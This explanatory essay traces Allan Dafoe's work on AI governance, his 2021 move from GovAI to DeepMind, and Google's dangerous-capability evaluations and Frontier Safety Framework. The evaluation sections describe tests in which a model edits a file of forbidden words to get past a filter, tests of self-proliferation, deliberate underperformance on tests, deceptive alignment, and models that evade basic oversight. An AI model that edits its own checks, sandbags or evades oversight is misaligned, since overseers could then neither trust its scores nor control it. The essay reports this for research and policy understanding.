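# Allan Dafoe's move from the Centre for the Governance of AI to Google DeepMind

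## Dafoe's work and his view of how research could help, before 2021

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who works on AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. In 2018 he founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at the University of Oxford. In 2021 he stepped down as its leader to join DeepMind, Google's London-based AI company, where he now directs work on frontier safety and governance. Before the move, he had written at some length about how research on AI governance could affect the world, and those writings give a baseline for judging his decision.

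### From Cornell to Oxford

Dafoe's interest in AI dates from his undergraduate years. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that a graph in Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had persuaded him that very powerful computers would arrive within a hundred years. He thought Kurzweil was too optimistic about the social consequences. Looking for a way to study them, he entered a doctoral programme in science and technology studies at Cornell, where he wrote a master's thesis on technological determinism, and then moved to political science. His list of publications includes a 2012 Berkeley dissertation on reputation and war. According to the Oxford Martin School, his work as a professor at Yale covered peace between great powers, honour as a motive for war, and statistical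 methods for telling causes from correlations.

AI remained a subject Dafoe discussed socially. He would reassure friends that there was still time because machines were worse than people at the board game Go. That stopped being true in 2016 with DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Dafoe had planned to turn to AI once he had tenure, but instead he contacted Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

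GovAI traces its beginnings to the Global Politics of AI Research Group at Yale (2016) and the Governance of AI Program at Oxford (2017). Bostrom and Dafoe co-directed the Oxford programme, which grew out of a centre for strategic AI research founded in 2015, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018). GovAI took its present name in 2018, while still part of the Future of Humanity Institute, and became an independent non-profit in 2021. It was small throughout Dafoe's time, with five full-time researchers in 2018 and nine in 2020, when it also had 21 affiliates and collaborators, according to its annual reports. Its purpose then and since has been to help governments, companies and other institutions make better decisions about AI, through research and by bringing new people into the field.

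In 2020 Dafoe and seven co-authors, six of them at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. According to GovAI's summary, it urged AI researchers to build machines that can cooperate and help others cooperate. Dafoe later co-founded the Cooperative AI Foundation, a $15 million philanthropic foundation, and is one of its trustees.

### Technology opens the door

Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society and develops largely regardless of what particular people want. Dafoe's department at Cornell regarded it as a straw man. His teachers there were social constructivists, who explain technologies by the decisions, ideas and interests of the people involved. They point out that nobody knew in advance what a bicycle or a plane would look like. Dafoe thought that in rejecting a bad answer they had also dismissed a real question. He published his own answer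 in 2015 and explained it at length in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He had been at DeepMind for years by then, so hindsight may have influenced his account, but he had already sketched the same mechanism in the 2018 interview.

The argument starts from long trends that nobody seems to steer. The density of transistors on a chip has risen so regularly that people could forecast it years ahead. It is hard to imagine nuclear power arriving before coal power. Some trends were also bad for the people who lived through them. The health and welfare of the median person probably fell for a long time after the invention of farming, but farming spread anyway. Such trends would be strange if history were simply the sum of what people try to achieve.

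Older writers such as Langdon Winner and Jacques Ellul dealt with the puzzle by treating technology itself as a driving force. The constructivists replied that a close look at any episode shows only people making decisions. Dafoe grants that it looks this way from close up. He observes that scholars tend to find choice when they study small episodes and necessity when they study centuries, and that both findings may be right at their own scale. But the scholars who studied centuries lacked a mechanism to explain the necessity they found.

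In Dafoe's account, a group can take up a new technology, ignore it or ban it, and nothing in the technology compels it either way. But if the group wants its way of life to last and spread, it has to compete with other groups for resources and, over a long enough period, survive its neighbours' armies. Once one group uses the technology in a way that brings an advantage, the others must adopt it or lose ground. Dafoe answered an old argument against determinism, that technology merely opens a door, by saying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

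The mechanism can work even when wars are rare, because people foresee the threat and adapt before it arrives. Dafoe compares this to engineers testing a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes and watching them crash. This foresight makes the theory harder to check, because a reform that a government makes out of fear of its rivals can look the same in the archives as one it makes out of ideology.

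For that reason Dafoe looked for a society that had openly chosen the less competitive path, and found Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. By his account, Japan had firearms at the start of the period, but the shogunate gathered everyone who knew how to make guns in one place and paid them a stipend not to, until the skill was lost. He said the shoguns ruled for between 200 and 250 years, over a feudal order with the samurai at the top and little contact with the outside world.

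In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan to open the country to trade. His steamships moved upwind without sails. He demonstrated what his cannon could do to the shore, handed over white flags so that the Japanese could signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and said he would return in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, ending in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders set out to learn all they could about Western industry. Within several decades Japan was fighting the United States and Britain for control of Asia.

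Dafoe thinks the Japanese did choose, and that their choice lasted as long as stronger powers left them alone. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, added that the sea had given Japan time that a people on the Asian steppe would not have had. Dafoe picked the example because it illustrates the point well, and he says that few cases are so clean. It shows that competition can overturn a society's choice about technology, but not how often that happens, and two hundred years is a long time for a choice to hold. In his milder British example, local power plants suited the country's taste for local control and lasted until around the Second World War, when the extra cost became too much and Britain moved towards a national grid.

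Constructivists object on political as well as historical grounds. They argue that talking about a technology as though it were inevitable, with properties fixed in advance, deprives citizens of the chance to imagine it differently or refuse it. This objection predates the current argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is better than humans at most tasks. Dotson (2015) wrote that the antidemocratic slant of technological determinism was well recognised among scholars of technology. Dafoe replies that a naive picture of what is possible doesn't help citizens. In some places, structural forces fully counteract people's efforts, so he thinks those who want to shape history should work where their efforts can have a lasting effect.

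That advice is sound if one can tell the places apart beforehand, but the reply includes no way to do so. It also leaves part of the objection unanswered, because beliefs about what is inevitable are part of the competitive structure. Dafoe made this point in 2018 about Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin had made the remark offhand to children showing their science projects, and the world's press picked it up. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that a race becomes more likely if each country merely thinks the other is racing, so careless talk about a race is dangerous.

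### What AI governance needed

In *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the new field, Dafoe (2018) asked readers to suppose that, a year from now, a leading laboratory comes to believe that a big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas such as cyber-operations or persuasion within another 6 to 24 months. He framed AI governance as preparing for such situations, including working out what to advise the laboratory, governments and the public. It deals with whether the people building and using AI systems have the goals, incentives, time and organisational home to do it well, while AI safety deals with how to build the systems. He divided the research into the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and ideal institutions. He also named four routes to catastrophe: entrenched totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems with the wrong values, and a slow erosion of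 values as everyone trades what they care about for competitive strength. (The last is close to his determinism thesis, applied to the future.) He thought the right institutions were plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with all four. He also thought the problems needed attention before superhuman machines arrived. He told Wiblin and Harris that the AI of 2017 might already be enough to cause mass unemployment, global oligopolies and pervasive surveillance, or to expose the submarines on which nuclear deterrence rests. He called for "a social science of the AI revolution".

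*Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), which Dafoe wrote with the political scientist Remco Zwetsloot, draws on the same outlook to criticize how analysts usually sort AI risks. They divide them into misuse, where someone means harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding structural risk, which arises from the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. Their example is the crash in early 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly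 thinking of closing the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many such situations, changing how one person or firm behaves leaves the risk about the same, and only coordinated changes, through laws or shared norms, reduce it. That argument raises the question of why someone who holds this view would go to work for a single firm.

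### The 2020 theory of impact

Dafoe (2020) set out his theory of impact, an account of the steps by which his work should change outcomes, in a September post titled *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*. He wrote it mainly for longtermists, people who give great weight to humanity's distant future.

Dafoe began with the possible sources of danger, because they determine where effort should go. On the superintelligence perspective, one or a few machines come to outclass humans at everything that matters. On the ecology perspective, many different AI systems, some more like services or companies than agents, together change who holds power. On the third, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and causes harm through labour markets, surveillance and the military balance. Dafoe wrote that the more weight one gives to superintelligence arriving soon, the more sense it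 makes to concentrate on the groups most likely to build it and to help them have a good culture, good organisation and real safety expertise. Giving more weight to the other two perspectives is a reason to spread the work more widely, since existing governments and institutions would then strongly influence the outcome. He saw value in all three and was very unsure which would matter most, so he argued for a broad portfolio, with many links to computer science, social science and policymaking.

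The model has two stages. Company heads, generals, diplomats, AI researchers or activists may one day make very important decisions about AI, but nobody can say long in advance who will decide or when. So the first stage is to build up assets that will help those people decide well. Dafoe's list of assets includes technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, competent and well-motivated advisers, and the credibility and connections that get advisers a hearing. In the second stage, people draw on these assets to make the decision.

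Dafoe thought most people who fund research look at only one of its assets, the written answer to a specific question. He called this the product model, and it suits research whose product has a well-understood use, such as a COVID-19 vaccine. In AI governance, he attributed perhaps 80% of the value to what researchers learn along the way, the standing they gain, the wider range of experts who join in, and the young people whom the field trains and places in jobs. He called this the field-building model. Under this model, researchers should still concentrate on good papers, much as governments award science grants on the merits of the research but justify the money by the trained people and spin-off companies it produces. Dafoe expected the product to matter more as a problem becomes urgent and demands a written solution.

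He didn't explain how he arrived at the 80%, and it is best read as a strong hunch. He said that researchers have an incentive to talk up their products, since that is how they win grants. The head of an institute that trains people has a similar incentive to talk up training.

GovAI's record includes both research products and field-building. Dafoe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI developers would commit in advance to give away a substantial part of their profits if they captured an extremely large share of the world economy. GovAI says the proposal inspired an initiative on shared prosperity at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society body. For field-building, GovAI lists alumni in government, in think tanks, and at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither example shows that GovAI's work improved anyone's decisions, and on Dafoe's model the most important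 decisions may not have been made yet.

Dafoe regarded international control of AI as one of the most important problems in the field. He predicted that any blueprint written years in advance was almost certain to fail, but that drafting one would teach people a lot. His example was the history of nuclear weapons. In the first stage of that history, the novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and sketched what they would do to world politics. This helped others, including the physicist Leo Szilard, see ahead of time that a world with such weapons would need global control to avoid a disastrous arms race.

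The decisions came in 1945 and 1946, and they depended on things Wells could not have known: technical details of producing the bomb, Soviet espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, and the temperaments of Truman and Stalin. The most serious plan for international control, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, almost stopped it. Bernard Baruch, who was assigned to present the American plan to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly.

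There was no agreement. In the 2018 interview, Dafoe had mostly blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union, which suggests that good advice might not have been enough. The case is better evidence that prepared people can get a serious plan considered than that the plan will survive a contest between great powers. Dafoe still concluded that people who hope to help at such a moment need experts on a wide range of global issues who are ready to apply their knowledge to the diplomatic problem. They also need "trusted access" to the people with power.

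## The move in 2021 and the reasons he gave

Dafoe had some access of this kind himself, as an informal adviser to two of DeepMind's founders, and in 2021 he went to work for them. GovAI announced the move that June on the Effective Altruism Forum. The University of Oxford had said that he could not hold both jobs, and GovAI's standing as an Oxford research centre depended on his post there. GovAI therefore left the university and became an independent non-profit. Its staff had already considered doing this, because a non-profit would have less administration and most GovAI members worked elsewhere anyway, but it left when it did because of Dafoe's new job.

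In June, the plan was for Dafoe to stay on as a co-leader of GovAI. A reader objected in the comments that DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that regulation of AI could move Alphabet's share price. GovAI's research agenda included the question of when and how states might take control of AI companies, and the reader asked how having a co-leader on DeepMind's payroll would affect that work. The post's author replied that GovAI would go on studying regulation, and that its policy work had seldom argued for more or less of it. The author added that anyone with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the decision, for example if GovAI ever ranked AI companies by how responsibly they behaved.

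The plan had changed by the time GovAI relaunched later that year. Ben Garfinkel, a member of the original Yale group, was acting director. As president, Dafoe advised GovAI and worked on some of its research. He also sat on its five-person advisory board. At DeepMind, he headed the Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team.

Later biographies differ on his GovAI post mainly because they date from different years. The Oxford Martin School's undated profile, *Allan Dafoe*, lists him as a GovAI board member and as DeepMind's Director of Frontier Safety and Governance, a title he held by July 2024. He was no longer on the board listed in GovAI's annual report for 2025. As of November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page lists him as one of more than twenty affiliates and gives his title at Google DeepMind as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance.

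GovAI did well after Dafoe left, and Garfinkel still leads it, now as executive director. In 2021 it raised $3.8 million to fund its work over the following years. GovAI (2026) reported spending $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice what it spent in 2024. It ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff and a new London office, and 18,000 people had applied for its three-month fellowships. AI attracted a lot of money and interest throughout this period, so the growth doesn't show whether GovAI would have done better or worse under Dafoe. It does suggest that he could leave without wrecking the organization he had built.

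### The argument for going inside

GovAI's posts from 2021 explain why it left Oxford, but not why Dafoe wanted the job. He gave his reasons in the 80,000 Hours interview, published on 14 February 2025. He seems to have recorded it in the autumn of 2024, since he mentions meetings due in November and Wiblin treats Gemini 1.5 as Google's current model. Dafoe was therefore explaining his decision more than three years after he made it, and he was talking about the leaders of the company he worked for.

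The founders he had been advising were Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, and Shane Legg. The subjects were the safety, governance and strategy of AGI. Dafoe felt that he could have a lot of influence this way, but that "it helps to be inside the company", where he would understand the decisions better and could advise many more of the people who make them. He spoke informally, but his answer comes down to five premises:

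1. AGI is probably the most important development in history.
2. At turning points in history, a lot depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals.
3. Hassabis and DeepMind are very likely to influence how AGI develops.
4. An adviser can do more good inside the company than outside it.
5. Hassabis and Legg have the character one would want in people with such power, so it is worth strengthening their position as well as advising them.

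If AGI matters less than Dafoe thinks, founding GovAI was a mistake too, so AGI's importance can't determine which of the two jobs was better. That depends on the other four premises.

Dafoe cited the musical *Hamilton*, in which a lot depends on who is in the room, to illustrate how much individuals matter. His own research is better evidence, though it gives mixed support to the case for being in the room. In March 2021, three months before the announcement, he and the historian Waqar Zaidi published a study of the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. According to GovAI's summary, they found that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical".

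Advice plausibly works better from inside a company, since an outsider who doesn't know what choices the company faces will often answer the wrong question. But an insider may still fail to change decisions, and when Dafoe explained the move, he gave no example of a decision that his advice had changed, though an employee may not be free to give one. Companies also take advice from outsiders. In 2025, GovAI researchers gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks, and requests for such help were growing. This may not fully substitute for working inside, since a company can welcome comments on a document it plans to publish and still exclude outsiders from the debate over whether to release a model.

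Dafoe judges leaders by whether they grasp the full stakes, care about safety, have the technical and organisational competence to build what needs building, and have the wisdom to make hard decisions under uncertainty. He included competence because good intentions in "clumsy hands" can still end badly. He found Hassabis and Legg extremely impressive by these standards. He had dealt with both before he joined, so he may well have thought this in 2021. His opinion is still weak evidence for anyone else, because people who think badly of a company's leaders tend not to join or stay, and those who do stay have good reasons not to criticise them in public. His standards also omit how free a leader is to act on good judgement.

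Another gap in the argument is that Dafoe compared DeepMind only with GovAI. Governments and rival laboratories also make important decisions about AI, and others from GovAI went to them. Jade Leung, who helped to found and lead GovAI, headed a team at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute. Perhaps the simplest explanation for Dafoe's choice is that two people at DeepMind already trusted him, and he would have needed time to build that trust elsewhere.

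None of this suggests that he had changed his mind about the risks. In 2018 he thought good institutions were close to necessary and sufficient for avoiding catastrophe, and in the later interview he described global coordination in nearly the same words. He argued that even a partial solution to alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) could be enough if the world could agree to use AI only where it was safe, but that a full solution might not be enough if great powers each built aligned systems and turned them on one another.

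It seems more likely that Dafoe changed his view of where his own time would do the most good, and left other kinds of work to other people, than that he had come to expect superintelligence sooner. Such a shift could explain the move, since he wrote in his 2020 post on theory of impact that working with the likely builders of AGI makes more sense the more weight one puts on superintelligence arriving soon. But in the month the move was announced, he and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding released a paper that treats AI as a general-purpose technology whose military effects are broad and delayed, much like those of electricity. By his own account, that perspective favours spreading effort widely. He had also planned to keep co-leading GovAI.

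### Good leaders under competition

Dafoe's faith in individuals is in tension with his thesis that military and economic competition overrides what particular groups choose. In the same interview he described the Cuban Missile Crisis as a danger that came from the structure of world politics. The American and Soviet leaders were legitimate and acting for their countries, and the weapons had no design fault, yet the leaders risked nuclear war. He also thinks that breakthroughs in AI tend to arrive within a window set by the price of computing power. Before the window opens, the hardware can't support the idea, and once computing is very cheap, any doctoral student might stumble on it. If that is right, no company head has much say over whether AGI comes, or even roughly when.

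He didn't connect the two ideas when he explained the move, but they can be reconciled by inference from his other remarks. In his theory, what two people build this week depends on their own ideas, and competition can take generations to override those ideas. Competition also favours whatever works, and more than one version of AGI may work. Dafoe told Wiblin that AGI could take many forms, and that it matters which of them people build and which abilities come first. He also thinks that large early investments can make it hard to change course later. An adviser at a leading developer might therefore have some influence over what kind of AGI arrives and with what safeguards, even if its arrival is settled.

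Whether this works depends on how much room competition leaves. Tokugawa Japan, surrounded by sea, kept its choice for two centuries, but DeepMind competes directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. Where customers want a safeguard, the market will probably supply it without Dafoe's help. He made this point himself about alignment research, guessing that if nobody had funded it out of concern for safety, the market might have produced the same techniques about two years later. Where a safeguard is expensive and customers don't care, a careful company that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors. A leader's character can make a lasting difference in the cases between these, which may be few.

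A leader can also try to change the rules for everybody, and Hassabis has at least called for this. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Hassabis's proposal for a standards body within the US government to oversee frontier laboratories, modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought structural risks required this sort of coordinated remedy. If advice from inside leads to more proposals of this kind, and governments adopt them, then Dafoe's two beliefs fit together well. But governments decide whether to create a regulator, and a proposal may not lead to one.

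Strengthening good leaders could also backfire under Dafoe's theory, because a developer that pulls ahead gives its rivals a reason to hurry. This matters less if they would have raced just as hard anyway.

### Who decides at DeepMind

All of this assumes that the people Dafoe admires have real power over what DeepMind does. Google had owned the company for seven years when he joined. For much of that time, Hassabis had been trying to spin DeepMind off, or at least to have it run independently. The attempt reportedly failed in 2021, the year Dafoe joined. It was therefore known from the start that Google could overrule the founders on a question that mattered enough to it.

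In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, into what Google DeepMind described as a single team led by Hassabis. This made his decisions more important, because the merged laboratory builds Gemini, the model that Dafoe told 80,000 Hours underpins everything Google is doing. The merger also tied those decisions more closely to Google's business, although Hassabis had earlier asked for independence.

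On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that he would become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. At the time, Google's next flagship model was months late, and several prominent researchers had left for rivals. Nolan mentioned no change in Legg's position.

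How much power Hassabis lost is disputed. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026), he wrote that the change would let him "focus on long-term strategy" and give him more time for science, including drug discovery. That could help Dafoe, since Dafoe first advised Hassabis on strategy for AGI. But an engineer quoted in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) said that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to the company's headquarters in California, and said that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. One unnamed engineer's account is weak evidence that Hassabis was slowly losing power before August. The formal change is certain, and Hassabis no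 longer runs the work on Gemini.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left on the same day to start a new company. Nolan reported Dean saying that working outside a public company would leave the team free to make choices that aren't purely in the company's financial interest. Dean had a new venture to promote, but he had also spent 27 years at Google and knew those limits firsthand.

Mowshowitz gives a stronger example in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Alex Turner, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind, had tried from inside the company to stop Google from agreeing to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, and had failed. By Mowshowitz's account, Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that nothing like this would happen. Either Hassabis still wanted that condition and could not hold Google to it,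 or he had changed his mind, in which case a leader's known views are a less reliable guide to later decisions than Dafoe assumes.

Dafoe's argument for advising from within can still hold after the change of leadership, because he had spoken of reaching many decision makers besides the two founders. It now depends on whether Kavukcuoglu and Pichai listen to him. His argument for strengthening good leaders was specifically about Hassabis and Legg, and he did not mention Kavukcuoglu when he made it.

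## What his team has done at DeepMind, 2021 to 2026

Dafoe's advice to DeepMind's leaders is private. His team's work on testing models and writing safety rules is easier to follow because Google publishes much of it, though usually in the company's name and without saying which team did what.

### From long-term strategy to testing models

Dafoe was both head of DeepMind's long-term strategy team and a senior staff research scientist, according to an undated biography at UC San Diego's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. By July 2024 the job had become more practical. In a biography from that month, he wrote that he oversaw dangerous capability evaluations, which test how well a model can do things that could cause severe harm. He also oversaw risk assessment, protocols for reducing risk, and strategy and policy for frontier models (general-purpose models, such as Gemini, that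 are among the most capable of their time).

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe divided his team's work into three parts. Frontier safety covers the evaluations, forecasts of when dangerous abilities will arrive, and plans for managing them. This work also led to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's published rules for handling extreme risks. In frontier governance, the team advises on norms, policies, regulations and institutions. In frontier planning, it tries to spot problems that more powerful AI could bring, and advises DeepMind, Google and the wider public about them. The team was "quite small" and relied on others at the company, including the technical safety, responsibility and policy teams.

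By April 2026, Dafoe's homepage listed his current title, Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. GovAI's profile of him still gave his old title in May. The new title doesn't include the word "safety", but it isn't clear whether responsibility for safety testing also moved elsewhere.

Dafoe was responsible for the testing in 2024, but his part in testing Gemini 4 is unknown. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's safety work on the new model, and Dafoe was not a co-author. But he hadn't signed the September 2025 announcement of a new version of the framework either, which SiliconANGLE (2025) attributed to Four Flynn, Helen King and Anca Dragan. His absence from these announcements is poor evidence that he lost responsibility for the testing, since other teams were already doing much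 of the technical work in 2024.

### The 2024 evaluations

The research most clearly linked to Dafoe in this period is *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), a DeepMind paper that he worked on closely and explained to 80,000 Hours. The researchers tested Gemini 1.0 in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (the ability to do the tasks needed to start copies of itself in the outside world), and self-reasoning. They dealt with biological and similar threats separately.

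The tests are meant to find the most a model can do in a dangerous area. If even its best performance is poor, the developer can conclude that the model doesn't pose an extreme risk of that kind. This only works if the testers draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call capability elicitation. Dafoe's example was Project Naptime, in which Google's security researchers gave language models an interactive environment, tools and room to reason, and found that the models did much better on cybersecurity tasks. He admitted that it often takes months of experimenting to discover everything a model can do.

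In most of the persuasion tests, people interacted with the model. One tested whether it could get someone to click on a link that in real life might lead to a virus. The self-reasoning tests examined whether a model understood its own situation well enough to change it. In one, the model had to write an email containing certain words, but a filter kept blanking them out. A mock directory that the model could open and edit contained a file listing the forbidden words. To succeed, the model had to notice that it was failing, find the file and remove the words from it.

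In another test, the model had only one search query to help it answer questions about two historical events, one from before its training data ended and one from after. To do best, it had to work out which event it couldn't already know about and search for that one. In some versions, the researchers made this easier by telling the model when its training data ended and when the events took place.

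Gemini 1.0 scored 3 out of 5 for persuasion, 2 for self-proliferation, and between 1 and 2 for both cybersecurity and self-reasoning. Dafoe called the five-point scale "very subjective", although the results used to assign the scores were more quantitative. Gemini 1.0 is now several generations old, so its scores are a historical baseline. In the interview, Dafoe was already telling people to read newer research as well.

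The paper also included forecasts by superforecasters (people with a record of accurate, well-calibrated predictions) from the Swift Centre, who estimated when models would reach particular scores on the tests. Dafoe found their answers thoughtful and reasonable, and better than a judgement that nobody writes down, though that is a low standard. He agreed that researchers still need to find out how well the method works, but wanted future studies to include such forecasts until someone shows that they don't help. Developers can predict very precisely how well a larger model will guess the next word of a text, but they are much worse at predicting when it will become useful to a hacker or a biologist.

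Wiblin worried that a safety policy built on such tests would fail if the tests missed something. Dafoe's main answer was to release models in stages, first inside the company, then to a small group of trusted testers, then to wider groups. Even after a full release, Google keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) private, so it can add safeguards if a dangerous ability is discovered later. It could not do this after publishing the weights, because anyone could keep a copy.

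A capable model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. If it can do this, a low score is no longer good evidence that it is safe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a check for deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to putting certain safeguards in place if tests like these show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Google published version 1.0 in May 2024. It was six pages long and covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Wiblin described it as a kind of promise to write the full set of commitments the following year.

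Version 2.0, released in February 2025, recommended a level of security for each danger threshold to make the most capable models harder to steal (Google DeepMind, 2025). It also addressed deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its makers' goals, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* in AGORA, an archive of AI rules. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added harmful manipulation as a risk. According to Google DeepMind's announcement (2025), it also defined the thresholds more sharply and explained more fully how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable.

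Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released on 17 April, adds a lower tier of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for significant but not severe harm. One concerns models that understand their situation and can get around basic oversight, so that Google can't rule out that they could undermine human control. The 2024 self-reasoning tests measured an early form of this ability. The new version also recommends stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

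The main thresholds are critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a severe risk without added safeguards. Google sets them by working out how a model could lead to severe harm and what capabilities this would require. For cyberattacks, staff and outside specialists studied several high-impact attacks. They estimated what each step cost the attacker and how far AI might reduce that cost, according to Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. The report cites a 2025 paper by Mikel Rodriguez and colleagues, including Dafoe, so he had some part in the research behind this threshold.

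Google defines the resulting threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1", as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. From there the process runs as follows:

1. Google tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, giving it tools and extra computing power to bring out its abilities. It can skip this step for a small, low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.
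2. It compares the results with an alert threshold, which it sets slightly below the critical level because a model might improve between one round of tests and the next.
3. If the model crosses the alert threshold, Google consults internal and external experts on how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the danger still looks distant, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.
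4. If the model reaches the critical level, Google adds safeguards, such as monitoring use, verifying users and training the model to refuse. It also checks that the weights are secure enough.
5. Staff write a safety case, an argument that these measures have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body has to accept it before a general release.
6. Google keeps watching for incidents after release and updates the safety case if necessary.

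For cyberattacks and other misuse, Google requires the safeguards and the safety case before it releases a model, but it can keep developing the model and using it internally without them. The rules for models that speed up AI research are stricter and also cover high-risk uses inside the company.

### What the latest models show

In autumn 2024, Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that cybersecurity was especially worth following. He could imagine "quite significant capabilities in cyber" within 6, 12 or 18 months, which meant by about spring 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released early that year, reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside analysis of Google's model card.

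Google was more cautious with its next models. It gave cybersecurity defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon before other users, Riley (2026) reported at the end of September in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. It did the same a month later with Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Constantin (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced that model as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity.

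Dafoe's forecast looks about right, though nobody can score it exactly because he never defined "significant". A model reached the alert threshold within his 18 months, and within about two years Google was restricting early access to give defenders a head start. He also said that the same skills would help defenders find weaknesses, and Google's release plan depends on that. But the forecast was fairly cautious, since language models were already good at programming when he made it.

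Google's findings on AI research are more reassuring. The framework's first threshold in that area is reached when the use of a model substantially accelerates AI progress compared with historical rates. In its report on Argon, Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, though models were automating some parts of the work with people still involved. For this threshold Google can draw on its own experience as well as tests, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. That makes sense, but the evidence is mostly inside the company, where outsiders can't check it.

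### How much the framework binds Google

The framework leaves Google a lot of discretion. When staff judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they may consider what other companies' models can already do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, another release adds little danger. This reasoning makes sense for a single decision, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Dafoe's academic work describes a similar problem, in which competition overrides individual choices. Google acknowledges part of the problem, writing that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

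Tests of individual models also miss structural risks, which Dafoe and Zwetsloot had described in 2019. Dafoe's example in the 80,000 Hours interview was the railway. Some historians argue that railways gave an advantage to whichever state mobilised its army first, and that their schedules made mobilisation hard to stop, neither of which anyone could have learned by inspecting a train.

At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, Google committed to testing its models and working on safeguards. In 2025, British parliamentarians accused it in an open letter of breaking that commitment, because its safety reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro came late. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

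The disagreement was partly about whether a preview counts as a release. Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, with the next to follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. People could therefore use a preview before they could read the full report. Google may well have done the tests in time, but the public had to take its word for it. Version 3.1 of the framework requires testing before the first general release but sets no deadline for publishing the results. Google was fairly prompt with Argon, publishing a report of more than ninety pages within weeks of giving the model to cybersecurity defenders.

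An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the latest update an improvement, mainly because of the lower tier of thresholds and the stronger security. It criticised Google for still relying on its own judgement, with little outside accountability, and called the new governance section thin. The criticism of that section is fair, because it is only one paragraph long and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews without naming a committee or official. Outsiders therefore can't tell who has the power to stop a release, or whether Dafoe has any say.

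### The argument over self-regulation

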